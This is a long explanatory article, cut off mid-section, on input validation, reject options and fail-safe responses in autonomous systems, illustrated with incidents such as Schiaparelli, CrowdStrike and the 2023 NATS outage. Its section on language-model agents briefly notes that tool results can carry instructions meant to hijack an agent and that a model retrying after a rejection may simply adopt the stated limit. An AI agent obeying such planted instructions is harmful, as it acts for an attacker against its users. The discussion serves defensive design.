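# Input admissibility checks and reject options in autonomous decision systems

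## What an input check decides

An input admissibility check is a test that a computer system runs on incoming data before acting on it. Driverless vehicles, automated insulin pumps, spacecraft and software agents all act on sensor readings, messages, records or documents from elsewhere. Any of these may be malformed, forged, out of date, out of range, in conflict with another source or missing. The component that runs the check, called the validator, determines whether the system may use a given input for a given decision. An input is admissible if it meets every stated condition for use in that decision at that time. Rejection means refusing to let an input, a prediction or a proposed action take effect as submitted.

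Programmers have long checked inputs such as dates typed into forms, and a form can return a bad date to the person who typed it. An autonomous system often has nobody to ask and little time to wait, so its designers must also decide in advance what it will do after rejecting an input.

### Admissible for which decision?

Whether a reading is valid depends on the decision it will be used for. A distance reading that is one second old is adequate for a passenger display but may be useless for braking, because the vehicle has moved since the sensor took it.

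The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this kind of distinction for continuous glucose monitors, the body-worn sensors that track blood sugar in people with diabetes. A reading can be good enough for a person to watch, or to use in treatment decisions, but not good enough for an automated insulin pump. FDA's *Classification of the Continuous Glucose Monitor Secondary Display* (2017) covers a second screen on which caregivers can follow a person's readings. The screen shows the same data as the primary display, but the order requires a label warning users not to base dosing decisions on it. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy requirements for sensors that can send readings straight to automated insulin dosing systems. Under the same regulation, FDA keeps a separate product code for sensors whose readings a person may use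 to decide on treatment, but which manufacturers do not intend for automated dosing.

Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's navigation encyclopedia, defines a satellite navigation system's alert limit as the largest position error allowed before the system should count as unavailable "for the intended application". The actual error is unknown in flight, so the receiver computes a protection level, a bound that the error has only a very small, prescribed probability of exceeding. The position is usable as long as the protection level stays within the alert limit. Navipedia's table of aviation requirements lists a horizontal alert limit of 4 nautical miles (about 7.4 km) for one class of en-route flight and 40 m for approaches with vertical guidance. With the same receiver and signal, a protection level of 100 m is therefore acceptable en route but not on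 approach.

Whether a system should accept an input depends on the input's timing as well as its purpose. NASA's guidance on invalid data describes a case from 1975, when someone inadvertently triggered a Viking spacecraft's safing sequence, stored on board for trouble in flight, while the spacecraft was still on the launch pad. The sequence enabled the thrusters, which fired to compensate for the Earth's rotation and wasted a significant amount of attitude-control gas. The guidance therefore calls for software to check both a command's format and whether the command suits the system's current state, and recommends that sender and receiver both do so where possible. Data needs the same check, since even plausible sensor values are suspect if they arrive before the instrument has power.

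### Three places to refuse

A system built around a machine-learning model can reject the input before the model runs, the prediction after it runs, or the action before it takes effect.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls a filter in front of the model a separated rejector. The filter gives each input x a score r(x). If the score is above zero, the system returns the model's prediction h(x); otherwise it returns nothing. Because the filter doesn't use the prediction, engineers can add it to any existing model. However, it can only measure how closely an input resembles the training data, so it can't detect when the model is uncertain between two answers on an ordinary input.

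A check on the prediction, which Hendrickx and colleagues call a dependent rejector, uses a score r(x, h) that draws on the model as well as the input, usually through some measure of the model's confidence. It gives the model a reject option, the ability to return no prediction when a prediction would be too risky. Chow's rule, from 1970, sets the threshold by weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for abstaining. A dependent rejector is only as good as its confidence measure. Some designers instead train one model that has "no prediction" among its possible outputs, in which case nobody can separate the effect of the rejector from that of the predictor.

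Work on aircraft landing suggests that even a good input filter would not remove the need to check the prediction. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a model that finds the runway in a camera image. They distinguish monitors that test whether operating conditions are those the designers intended, monitors that look for images unlike the training data, and monitors that look for anomalous behaviour in the model itself. Drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, they point out that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, since a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

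The last chance to refuse comes when the controller proposes an action. *LabGuard* (2026) describes software that turns written laboratory rules into guards on an automated laboratory agent. Each guard contains a function that checks a proposed action against the current state, a scope that limits the check to relevant actions, and a setting for what happens on a violation. A rule about incompatible chemicals, for example, becomes a material-compatibility check. A safety filter, which pairs such a monitor with a fallback that replaces unsafe actions, also checks proposed actions. These checks can catch a bad decision whatever caused it, but they rely on information about the current state, which also comes from inputs. If the record of a flask's contents is wrong, the guard may approve a dangerous mixture.

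### Verdicts and responses

A check returns one of three verdicts: pass if the input met the condition, fail if it did not, and undetermined if the validator could not complete the check, for example because a field was blank, a reference database did not respond or time ran out. Access control, which governs who may do what to which resource, uses similar terms. A draft standard from OASIS, an industry standards body, defines the decisions Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable.

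"Undetermined" should stay separate from "pass" and "fail", though designers are often tempted to merge it with one of them. Treating it as a pass accepts the input without the required examination, which is called a vacuous pass. Treating it as a fail is safer in many settings, but it blames the input for a fault in the validator and misdirects whoever investigates. Such faults are common. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, service interruptions and alert overload among the ways monitors fail, and concludes that designers must specify what happens when they do.

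The verdict leaves the response open. The main options are:

- accept: the decision uses the input as it stands;
- accept with a flag: the decision uses the input, and a mark warns later components or operators of a doubt;
- substitute: another value takes the input's place, such as the last good reading, a reading from a redundant source or an estimate;
- ask again: the system requests a new message or waits for another reading;
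- abstain: the model returns no prediction, and the case may go to a person;
- fall back: a simpler action or a different controller takes over;
- stop: the system ceases to operate, ideally in a safe state.

The right response depends on what the input is for. NASA suggests that software may ignore an erroneous value from a non-critical temperature sensor, while a navigation system may do better to estimate the missing value. In every case, NASA calls for an analysis of how long the software should keep operating without valid data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly calls for a required response and a deadline for each monitored condition, since a correct alarm is of little use once it is too late to intervene safely.

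### Wrong verdicts and unfinished checks

A false acceptance occurs when the validator passes an input it should refuse. One probably caused the loss of Mars Polar Lander. According to NASA's record of lessons learned, the spacecraft's touchdown sensors generated brief spurious signals when the legs deployed, and the software probably mistook one for a landing. Engineers knew about these signals, but neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for proof that the software was immune to them. A common defence is to require several matching signals in a row before acting.

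A false rejection refuses an input that should pass. On 28 August 2023, the flight-plan software of NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, received a plan with two waypoints that shared a name but lay in different places, both outside UK airspace. NATS (2023) traced that day's disruption to this plan. The software confused the two places and, as Airport Technology reported, could neither reject the plan nor approve it. The primary system and its backup both went into a fail-safe mode, and controllers had to process plans by hand. iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* reported more than 1,500 cancelled flights. Strictly speaking, the software reached no verdict on the one plan, but the fail-safe response stopped automatic processing of every plan, including the valid ones waiting behind it.

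A system that refuses when it cannot complete a check is fail-closed, and one that accepts is fail-open. Google's quota check failed closed by accident in the cloud outage of 12 June 2025. According to Google's account, quoted by Willison (2025), a policy with unintended blank fields reached the service that checks requests against quotas, and the code that read the blanks crashed repeatedly in every region. BTW Media reported that many Google interfaces then returned errors. A fail-open version would have let requests through whenever it could not read the policy. Some customers might have exceeded their quotas for a few hours, which seems minor compared with a worldwide outage.

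Insulin dosing instead favors a fail-closed check, because a fail-open check would let a pump act on an unverified number. But failing closed does not guarantee safety, which depends on what the system does after rejecting the input. A vehicle that discards an obstacle report because it cannot verify the report, and then drives on, has failed closed with respect to the input and may still hit the obstacle.

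Reducing false acceptances usually increases false rejections. In navigation, the dangerous kind of false acceptance is called hazardously misleading information: the system indicates that it is available while the position error exceeds the alert limit. Engineers can make this rarer by using a larger protection level, which is the bound on position error. But a larger bound will also exceed the alert limit more often when the position is good, which is why, as Navipedia notes, requirements on false alarms can restrict how large the bound may be.

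### What a passed check leaves open

A value can be well formed, correctly signed, recent and within range, and still be false. A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key and shows that nobody altered the message afterwards. If the sensor holding the key is faulty, its wrong readings still carry valid signatures. A range check rejects only impossible values, so it passes most wrong ones.

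Even formal accuracy requirements allow substantial error. The FDA's 2022 order requires clinical data showing, with 95 percent confidence, that more than 87 percent of a sensor's readings fall within 20 percent of the laboratory value. A sensor can meet that requirement even if more than one in ten of its readings fall outside that range. The order also limits the larger errors, but a validator that receives only the reading cannot identify them.

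In 2025 the FDA issued an alert about certain Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings. A person who trusts such a reading may eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. By 14 November 2025 Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, and by 7 January 2026 the number of injuries had reached 860, according to FOX 13 News (2026). These sensors exist to detect low glucose, so a range check that excluded low values would also have suppressed true warnings. Detecting a false low requires other evidence, such as a second measurement, which may also be wrong.

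### A worked example: the shuttle

In this example, which uses invented figures, an automated shuttle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It measures the gap to the obstacle with radar, lidar (which uses laser light) and a camera, each of which delivers a reading every 50 milliseconds. The shuttle can brake at 6 m/s², losing 6 m/s of speed each second. The gap is the input it uses to decide when to brake.

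### The order of the checks

A sensible default runs from the simplest question to the most involved:

1. Can the system parse the input, and are all the fields present and of the right type?
2. Do the values fall within their permitted ranges?
3. Did the input come from an acceptable source, unaltered?
4. Is it recent enough?
5. Does it agree with other sources and with the current state of the system?
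6. Is the model likely to get it right?

The main reason to check structure first is that the later checks depend on it. A validator cannot calculate a message's age if it cannot read the timestamp, or compare two distances if one is blank. Google's outage shows what can happen when code assumes a missing field is present. A test for blanks before that code ran could have returned "fail" for one policy and left the service running.

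The order of the checks also affects how much computing time they take. Suppose that check A takes time a and rejects a share p of inputs, that check B takes time b and rejects a share q, and that the two reject independently. Running A first takes a + (1 − p)b on average, because B only runs on what A lets through. Running B first takes b + (1 − q)a. A should therefore go first whenever a/p is less than b/q, meaning that it takes less time per rejection. A fast check that almost never rejects anything may therefore belong second.

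The time saved by running the faster check first depends on how many inputs it rejects. Suppose a structural check takes 0.01 milliseconds and a comparison across sensors takes 2 milliseconds. If the structural check rejects 1 percent of inputs, putting it first brings the average to 1.99 milliseconds, which is a negligible saving. If someone floods the system with junk and the structural check rejects 90 percent, the average drops to 0.21 milliseconds. Hendrickx and colleagues similarly note that a filter in front of a model helps most when the model takes a lot of computation to run.

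The order has exceptions. Where a signature covers the raw bytes of a message, it is often wiser to verify the signature before a complicated parser reads the contents, because a forged message may be built to exploit the parser. If an input must pass every check anyway, changing the order affects the amount of computation and the reason logged, but not which inputs get through, provided that no check crashes.

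## Checking format and bounds

The validator first checks an input's structure and range against an input contract, which is a written list of the conditions an input must meet to be admissible. The people who build the sensor, the validator and the braking software should all work from the same contract, because serious failures can follow when they don't.

### Writing an input contract

The table shows a possible contract for the shuttle's gap reading, with invented figures. Each message has six fields: the sensor's name, its status, the gap, the closing speed, the unit and the time of measurement.

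| Part of the contract | Condition | A message that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Six fields in a fixed order, with nothing after the last | A seventh value follows the time |
| Type | The gap, if given, is a finite decimal number | The gap field contains "twelve" |
| Length | At most 64 bytes | The message runs to 2,000 bytes |
| Units | The unit field reads "m", for metres and metres per second | The unit field reads "ft" |
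| Required fields | Sensor, status, unit and time are always present | The time is blank |
| Permitted values | Status is "measuring", "no target" or "fault"; the gap is between 0.5 and 150 m | The gap is −4 m |
| Relations between fields | The gap holds a number if the status is "measuring", and is blank otherwise | Status "no target" with a gap of 12 m |
| Current state | The sensor has finished its power-up test | A reading arrives during the test |

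Units are easy to leave out because a bare number looks complete. Suppose a replacement radar reports in feet and sends "30" for an obstacle about 9 m away. The braking software reads this as 30 m. At 15 m/s the shuttle needs 18.75 m to stop, so it appears to have enough room when it can no longer stop in time. A range check would not catch the error, because 30 is a permissible gap in either unit.

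The "no target" status is there for a similar reason. Without it, a programmer has to pick a number, such as 0 or 999, to mean that the radar found nothing, and sooner or later another programmer's code will treat that number as a distance.

The last row of the table reflects the rule in NASA's guidance that data must suit the system's current state. The guidance collects requirements from several NASA centres. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires flight software to detect and respond safely to data that is corrupted, has the wrong format or out-of-range values, or is invalid in the current context. To check context, it suggests that a command handler compare each command with the mode of the whole system, and that each software module compare it with the module's own state. Marshall Space Flight Center requires integrity checks on data that enters or leaves the computing system. It also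 requires designers to plan the response to each fault in advance, so that the response doesn't itself send questionable commands to thrusters or motors.

A NASA lesson learned shows why the input contract should include the system's state. A commercial satellite had no software checks on command constraints. Its gyroscope was set to a sensitivity incompatible with a thruster test in orbit, and the satellite went into a severe spin.

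Outside spaceflight, a common reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control on input validation, SI-10, calls for checking the validity of the inputs that the organization has specified. NIST's discussion of the control adds that a check should cover both syntax and meaning, including character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. The most recent changes NIST listed, in August 2025, did not include SI-10.

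Six optional enhancements go further. Among other things, they call for organizations to:

- let only authorized people override the check by hand, and audit each use;
- resolve validation errors within a set time, including their underlying causes;
- verify that the system behaves in a predictable, documented way when it receives invalid input;
- consider how a response to bad input affects the timing of other components.

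The organization chooses which inputs to list, so the control covers only those it thought to include. Designers may not think of a configuration file or a rule update as an input, though either can affect a system's behavior as much as a sensor reading does.

### Accepting only known-good forms

A programmer can write a check as a list of things to refuse or a list of things to accept. The second is usually safer, because the check then refuses inputs that nobody anticipated.

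Two range checks that agree on every ordinary number can treat NaN ("not a number") differently. NaN is the special value computers use for the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number is false. A check that rejects a gap "if it is below 0.5 or above 150" therefore lets NaN through, while a check that accepts a gap only "if it is at least 0.5 and at most 150" stops it.

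NIST's enhancements apply the same idea to whole inputs by restricting them to trusted sources or approved formats. This strictness causes more false rejections. If the radar's manufacturer adds a fourth status, "measuring, reduced accuracy", a strict validator will reject every reading that carries it, including accurate ones. The contract therefore needs a version number and a rule for additions. The rule might allow the validator to ignore unknown fields in a designated part of the message, but never an unknown status.

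### Parsing once

After checking an input, a program can either keep the original text or convert it into something more useful. Alexis King argued for conversion in an influential 2019 essay on programming, *Parse, don’t validate*. As *parse dont validate typescript*, a later commentary, explains the distinction, a validator in King's sense only approves the data, while a parser returns either a more precise type or the reason it couldn't produce one. (King uses "validator" more narrowly than this reference does; a parser that can refuse an input is also a validator here.)

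For the shuttle, parsing would turn the text "23.4" into a value of type Gap, which the program can create only from a finite number of metres within the permitted range. The braking function would accept only a Gap, so a programmer who tried to pass it raw text or a speed would get an error before the shuttle left the depot. The braking function would not need to repeat the range check, and nobody could forget to run it.

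The alternative, called shotgun parsing, is to scatter checks throughout the program. *parse dont validate*, a set of notes on the same idea, points out that this takes away the program's ability to reject an invalid input instead of processing it. By the time a late check finds the fault, the program may already have acted on part of the message. The shuttle might have updated its map with the obstacle's position before a check found that the time was blank.

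A system should also parse each input only once, because two parsers may read the same bytes differently. In March 2025 GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* described such a flaw in ruby-saml, a library that many applications use to let people log in through a separate identity service. The service sends a signed XML document naming the user, and ruby-saml used two different XML parsers to verify it. Researchers found documents in which the two parsers located different signatures, so both halves of the verification succeeded even though they checked different parts of the document. An attacker with one validly signed document could therefore log in as any user.

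According to GitHub's analysis, the deeper fault was that the two halves were not linked. Even with two parsers, the library would have been safe in this case if it had taken the document's fingerprint from the part whose signature it had verified. The general rule is to use only the exact data that passed the check. A system breaks this rule, even when nobody is attacking it, if it validates a message and then passes the original bytes to another component to parse again. For instance, if a message contains the gap twice, the validator may read the first value and the braking software the last.

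### How tolerant should a receiver be?

Strict checking conflicts with the robustness principle, well-known advice from the early internet to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". The advice appeared in the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, right after an admission that people might interpret the specification differently. Tolerance let programs written by different people work together before anyone had settled the details.

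In the Internet Architecture Board document *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that engineers have applied the robustness principle too widely. They still want software to recover from bugs and withstand attacks, but they object to accepting input that the specification doesn't cover, especially by guessing what the sender meant.

The main argument for strictness is that if receivers accept a faulty message, the sender's developers have no reason to fix the fault. Other receivers then have to accept it too, and eventually the fault becomes part of the standard in practice. In one case, some widely used web servers dropped a connection if the opening message ended with an empty field of a certain kind, so developers of client software had to arrange their messages around the bug. Strictness also sustains itself, since a new program that breaks the rules fails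 at once and its developer finds out why.

Thomson and Schinazi acknowledge that their advice depends on being able to update the software, which is impossible for some devices. They also acknowledge that flexibility can help when ordinary people write the input, as with web pages. The Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the guidance applied in every situation.

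Input checks can be too strict, as internet routing shows. Routers exchange information about available paths, and they sometimes pass on details without checking them. The original standard required a router to reset its whole session with a neighbour after receiving an invalid update. Many implementations responded more mildly, such as by treating only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted this practice and gave precise rules for each kind of error. Britain's flight-plan software in 2023 could not set aside a single faulty plan in this way.

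The case for strictness is generally stronger for autonomous systems than it was for the early internet. One organization often controls both the sender and the receiver, so it can correct the sender. A wrong guess about what a sender meant may also move a vehicle or deliver a drug. But Thomson and Schinazi quote a version of the robustness principle under which receivers should silently discard faulty input when in doubt. That would be dangerous in the shuttle, where a discarded obstacle report could look the same as an empty road. The validator should refuse the message, tell the braking software, and log the reason.

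### A mismatch the validator could not see

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike passed the company's validator and, on 19 July 2024, crashed computers at hospitals, airlines and other organizations around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company can send it new detection rules without changing the program. Its Content Interpreter compares each rule with a row of inputs describing activity on the computer. Before the company releases the rules, a Content Validator checks them against a file of definitions.

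CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definitions file listed 21 for a type of rule introduced that February, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This had no effect for months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read the missing input. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there.

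One of the rules released on 19 July had a real pattern in that position. The validator passed it because the definitions file listed a 21st input. The interpreter then tried to read an item beyond the end of a 20-item list. Part of Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system, where such a memory error crashes the whole computer.

The validator compared the rule with a contract, but the contract incorrectly described the software that would use the rule. As in the parser problem, two components used different descriptions of the same data. Generating both the definitions and the sensor code from a single source would prevent that kind of mismatch.

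CrowdStrike added a check on the number of inputs that runs when engineers build the sensor, and a check in the interpreter that stops it reading past the end of the list. It also wrote tests that put a real pattern in every field, changed the validator, and introduced staged releases so that a bad update would reach fewer machines. The interpreter check is particularly valuable because it works even if the definitions file is wrong. Where an error would crash the system, a safeguard that takes little compute is worth keeping, even though parsing once may remove the need to repeat a range check.

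### Schemas for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a function's name and input values, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data. Ordinary software runs the function. A schema is the part of the input contract that software can check automatically. It typically specifies the fields, their types, which ones are required and which values they may take.

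Suppose an agent manages the shuttle's route and can call a tool that sets a temporary speed limit. The schema might require a zone from a fixed list, a speed from 5 to 50 km/h and an end time in a standard format. It would reject a call with a misspelled zone, a speed of 500 km/h or no end time. But a call that raised the limit to 50 km/h outside a school at 8.30 in the morning would pass, because every field in it is valid.

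The validator could catch that call only with facts that the call does not contain, such as the school's hours, the state of the road and the agent's authority to change the limit. Some schema languages can express simple relations between fields, but checks like these usually need separate code. *LabGuard*, for example, uses guards that compare a proposed action with the current state of a laboratory.

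Developers can also restrict a model as it writes, so that it can produce only text that fits the schema. This prevents most formatting errors but not wrong values. It may make wrong values harder to notice, because a malformed call would have been a sign that something had gone wrong. The model may also invent a value for a required field, such as an end time, when it has no information about one. If the schema allows "unknown" as a value, the software can reject the call or refer it to a person.

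After rejecting a call, systems commonly return the error message so that the model can try again. This works well for a misspelled zone. But if a call requests 60 km/h and the error message gives the maximum as 50, the model may retry with 50, and that call passes although nobody has established that 50 is safe. Designers can limit the number of attempts and send calls that violate a safety limit to a person instead of back to the model.

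The results that tools return to the model also need schemas, but a schema provides less protection here. It can require a web page to be text under a certain length, but it cannot determine whether that text contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. For databases, NIST recommends interfaces that keep data separate from commands, so that nothing in the data can change what a command does. Language models offer no equally firm separation because they receive instructions and data as one stretch of text, so the source of the text matters as well as its form.

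### Range, rate and relations

Limits on sensor readings come from physics (a gap cannot be negative), the sensor's specification (such as the radar's maximum range), and experience of normal operation. A validator can safely reject a physically impossible value, but an unusual value may be a true reading of an unusual event, so flagging it is often better than rejecting it.

A sensor that reaches its maximum reading is saturated, and the true value may be higher than the reading. If the permitted range includes that maximum, a saturated reading will always pass the range check. The contract should either exclude the maximum or require the sensor to send a saturation flag that the validator must act on.

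A limit on the rate of change catches values that are possible in themselves but not so soon after the last one. At 15 m/s, the shuttle gets 0.75 m closer to a stationary obstacle between readings. Suppose the random error of each reading has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The difference between two readings contains both errors, so its standard deviation is 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28 m. Allowing three standard deviations gives an acceptable change of −0.75 ± 0.85 m, or from −1.60 m to +0.10 m.

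That limit would work badly on the road because obstacles move. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead while the radar is tracking a wall at 60 m, the distance falls by 40 m in a single reading. The limit would reject that reading, although it is correct and the shuttle has to brake for the pedestrian. A better design treats a sudden drop as a possible new obstacle and applies the rate limit only to sudden increases, because accepting an increase would make the shuttle brake later. The limit should also allow for the time since the last accepted reading. Otherwise, after one rejection, later readings may move further from the old value, and the validator may keep rejecting good ones indefinitely.

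Limits on the relation between fields can catch faults that range and rate-of-change checks miss. Suppose the radar freezes and reports the same gap for half a second, with a closing speed of 15 m/s. The reported gap is within range and isn't changing too fast. But at that speed it should have shrunk by 7.5 m, so at least one of the two fields is wrong. The check doesn't show which one, and the same problem arises when separate sensors disagree.

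All of these limits depend on knowing how noisy the sensor is. The Mars Observer spacecraft lost its inertial reference, which it needed to determine its orientation, several times on the way to Mars. According to NASA's lessons learned, this happened partly because engineers had used gyroscope noise figures from an in-house test that were more optimistic than the manufacturer's specification. NASA advises against relying on hardware to perform better than its specification. Reused software can also bring outdated limits with it, as happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket.

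### How often good readings fail

The number of false rejections that a limit causes is easy to calculate if the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. A reading then falls more than three standard deviations from the true value with probability p = 0.0027. That seems negligible, but a sensor that delivers 20 readings a second produces 72,000 an hour:

72,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 194 false rejections an hour.

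Whether this matters depends on how the shuttle responds. If it discards each rejected reading, it loses about one reading in 370 and gets another 50 milliseconds later. If it makes an emergency stop each time, it will stop every 19 seconds on average.

A persistence check reduces the number by waiting for several violations in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that three given readings all violate the limit is p³, or about 0.00000002:

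72,000 × 0.0027³ ≈ 0.0014 false alarms an hour.

That is about one in 700 hours of driving. But the alarm comes at least 100 milliseconds after the first violation, because two more readings have to arrive, and the shuttle travels 1.5 m in that time.

The delay can be much longer when the fault is small. Suppose the radar develops a constant error of three standard deviations, or 0.6 m. Random noise then pushes about half of its readings over the limit. Getting three in a row takes 14 readings on average, just as getting three heads in a row takes 14 coin tosses. That is 0.7 seconds, or more than 10 m of travel. A fault that affected only every other reading might never trigger the alarm. Engineers can instead require any three violations in the last five readings, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 0.0085 an hour under the same assumptions.

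These figures depend mostly on the assumption that errors are independent. Real errors often come in groups. For example, a wet surface may disrupt the radar for half a second, or vibration may affect a whole series of readings. Smoothing the data before the check also groups errors, because successive averages share most of their readings.

Suppose the share of violations stays the same, but each violation has a 10 percent chance of being followed by another. The 194 violations then form about 175 runs, of which 1 percent last for three readings or more. That makes about 1.7 false alarms an hour, more than 1,000 times the figure for independent errors. If the chance is 50 percent, there are about 97 runs, a quarter of which last that long, and the rate rises to about 24 false alarms an hour.

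| Chance that one violation follows another | False alarms per hour with three in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.27 percent (independent errors) | 0.0014 |
| 10 percent | 1.7 |
| 50 percent | 24 |

Underestimating the noise also has a large effect. If the true standard deviation is one and a half times the assumed value, the three-sigma limit is really a two-sigma limit. Three violations in a row then occur six or seven times an hour, even with independent errors.

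Engineers should therefore measure how errors cluster before relying on a persistence check. They can take recordings in which the true gap is known and count how often a reading outside the limit is followed by another. Single violations are common, so a few hours of recordings can give a useful estimate if they include the bad weather and rough roads that make errors cluster.

Using different rules for different responses also helps. The shuttle can discard a reading as soon as it violates the limit, but wait for three violations in a row before it declares the radar faulty. That way, it doesn't act on the first two suspect readings while it waits for the third.

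### Schiaparelli's impossible altitude

Schiaparelli was a European test lander that crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. The inquiry's public report, *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), shows how a crash can still happen when a saturated sensor, a validity flag and a failed consistency check are all present.

Just after the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its designers had expected, and the unit that measured its rotation reached its maximum. The unit correctly raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The software added this false rotation to its estimate of the lander's orientation, which became wrong by about 165 degrees, so the lander seemed to be nearly upside down.

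Engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when they accepted the unit. It actually lasted about one second, according to a European Space Agency (ESA) statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). If the error built up steadily, a 15-millisecond flag would have added only about 2.5 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded with a flag that short.

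The lander's radar worked properly. It measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software converted this into an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. The cosine is negative for angles greater than 90 degrees, so at 165 degrees a distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of about −3.9 km. Nothing on board checked whether the altitude was plausible.

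The software compared the radar's measurements with those of the rotation and acceleration unit, and this check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had expected any such conflict to come from a radar fault. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway. It combined that data with the wrong orientation, which it never checked.

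The software released the parachute and started the thrusters because the altitude appeared to be below zero. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* notes that the thrusters fired for three seconds instead of 30. The lander then fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at around 540 km/h.

Tolker-Nielsen recommends several simple checks for future landers:

- the altitude cannot be negative;
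- it cannot change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second;
- the downward acceleration during the final descent cannot exceed gravity;
- the measurements should roughly match the timeline predicted before the flight.

The software could also have checked the orientation against the radar readings, since a nearly upside-down lander would not have received echoes from the ground. None of these checks would have required an additional sensor.

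Rejecting the altitude would still have left the lander falling towards Mars without a usable one. The inquiry board believed the lander might have been able to land with the equipment on board, for example by using the radar to work out which way was down. The designers would have had to build and test back-up control modes for this before launch.

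## Checking where an input came from

A message can meet every format and range condition in its input contract and still come from the wrong source. Suppose the shuttle's front and rear radars are the same model, and a technician swaps their cables. The rear radar reports a gap of 60 m, a permitted value in the right unit, and the braking software treats it as the distance to whatever is ahead. To catch this, the validator has to check the reading's provenance, the record of what produced an input and how it reached the system.

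### Labels, senders, messages and histories

Someone who says that a system "knows the source" of an input may mean any of four things:

- The input has a source label, a field that names its source, such as "front radar". Whoever writes the message also writes the label, so a forger can fill it in as easily as the radar can.
- The system has authenticated the sender, meaning that the sender has proved it holds a particular secret key.
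- The message is unaltered since the sender produced it. A simple checksum can detect accidental damage, but anyone who changes the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match.
- The value has a traceable history of production, which records the instrument that measured it and the software that processed it afterwards.

An input's history matters because some values were never measured. *Silent Success* (2026) lists a defect in which a system stored a computed curve under the name "temp_probe_1", and the name was then taken to show where the data came from. A signature on that data would have proved which program stored the curve, but not that the values came from a probe.

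### Verifying a message step by step

Message authentication codes (MACs) and digital signatures are two common ways to authenticate a sender and detect changes to a message. With a MAC, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender calculates a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the tags match. With a digital signature, the sender signs the message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot use that key to create a new one.

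If the shuttle's radar, lidar and camera all use the same MAC key, a valid tag shows that one of them or the receiver produced the message, but not which one. Each sensor therefore needs its own key.

For a signed or tagged message, the validator can proceed as follows:

1. Look up the sender's key in the validator's own list. The message may name the sender, but it must not supply the key or choose the method, because a forger could then supply their own.
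2. Confirm that the key is still in use. Its owner may have withdrawn it after a theft or a repair.
3. Verify the tag or signature over the exact bytes received. A mismatch means that the message changed on the way or that its sender did not have the key.
4. Read the fields from those same bytes, to avoid a flaw like the one in ruby-saml.
5. Compare the subject and purpose of the message with the decision at hand.
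6. Check that this sender may make this kind of claim.
7. Check that the message is new, since a recorded copy of a genuine message passes every earlier step.

If the key list is unavailable, the verdict is "undetermined", because the validator has learned nothing about the message.

A longer MAC tag is harder to guess. A 24-bit tag has about 16.8 million possible values. An attacker who sends 20 messages a second with random tags would need about 10 days, on average, to get one accepted. With a 64-bit tag, the average is about 29 billion years. A validator that raises an alarm after a few bad tags makes even the short tag much harder to guess.

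### Binding a message to its subject and purpose

The signed part of a message should include what the reading describes and what it is for. If each radar signs its own position along with the gap it measures, and the cables are swapped, the front channel receives a message marked "rear radar" and the validator rejects it. If the position is outside the signed part, someone can change it without invalidating the signature.

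An input's purpose also matters. The depot might send the shuttle simulated readings to test its brakes. If these use the same key as live readings and nothing marks them as tests, a leftover reading that shows a clear road could pass the check while the shuttle is in traffic.

Authorisation depends on the claim as well as the sender. For example, the operator might authorise a roadside camera to report obstacles that a bend hides from the shuttle, but not to cancel an obstacle that the shuttle has detected. A false report of an obstacle causes an unnecessary stop, while a false all-clear could cause a collision.

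A genuine document is easily mistaken for an authoritative one. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) points out that an agent can reach the expected decision while relying on a draft, an expired waiver or an exception from another field, all of which may be genuine records from the right organization. Salas built a system that records which authority and facts each decision relies on. One of its authorisation rules prevented the system from settling a case unless the required kinds of authority were present. On synthetic cases prepared outside its original setting, the rule blocked every complete case as well as every incomplete one. The software enforced the rule correctly, but the rule did not suit the new cases.

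### Relying on a label

A test by Chu and Islam (2026), in *TWINGUARD-LITE*, shows how much can depend on whether a source label is true. Their software protects a patient's digital twin, a computer model of one patient that keeps clinical information over time. Each proposed update goes through three checks:

- The provenance check requires an authoritative source label on any medication, diagnosis or laboratory result.
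- The contradiction check rejects a drug if a short list says it conflicts with one already recorded for the same hospital admission.
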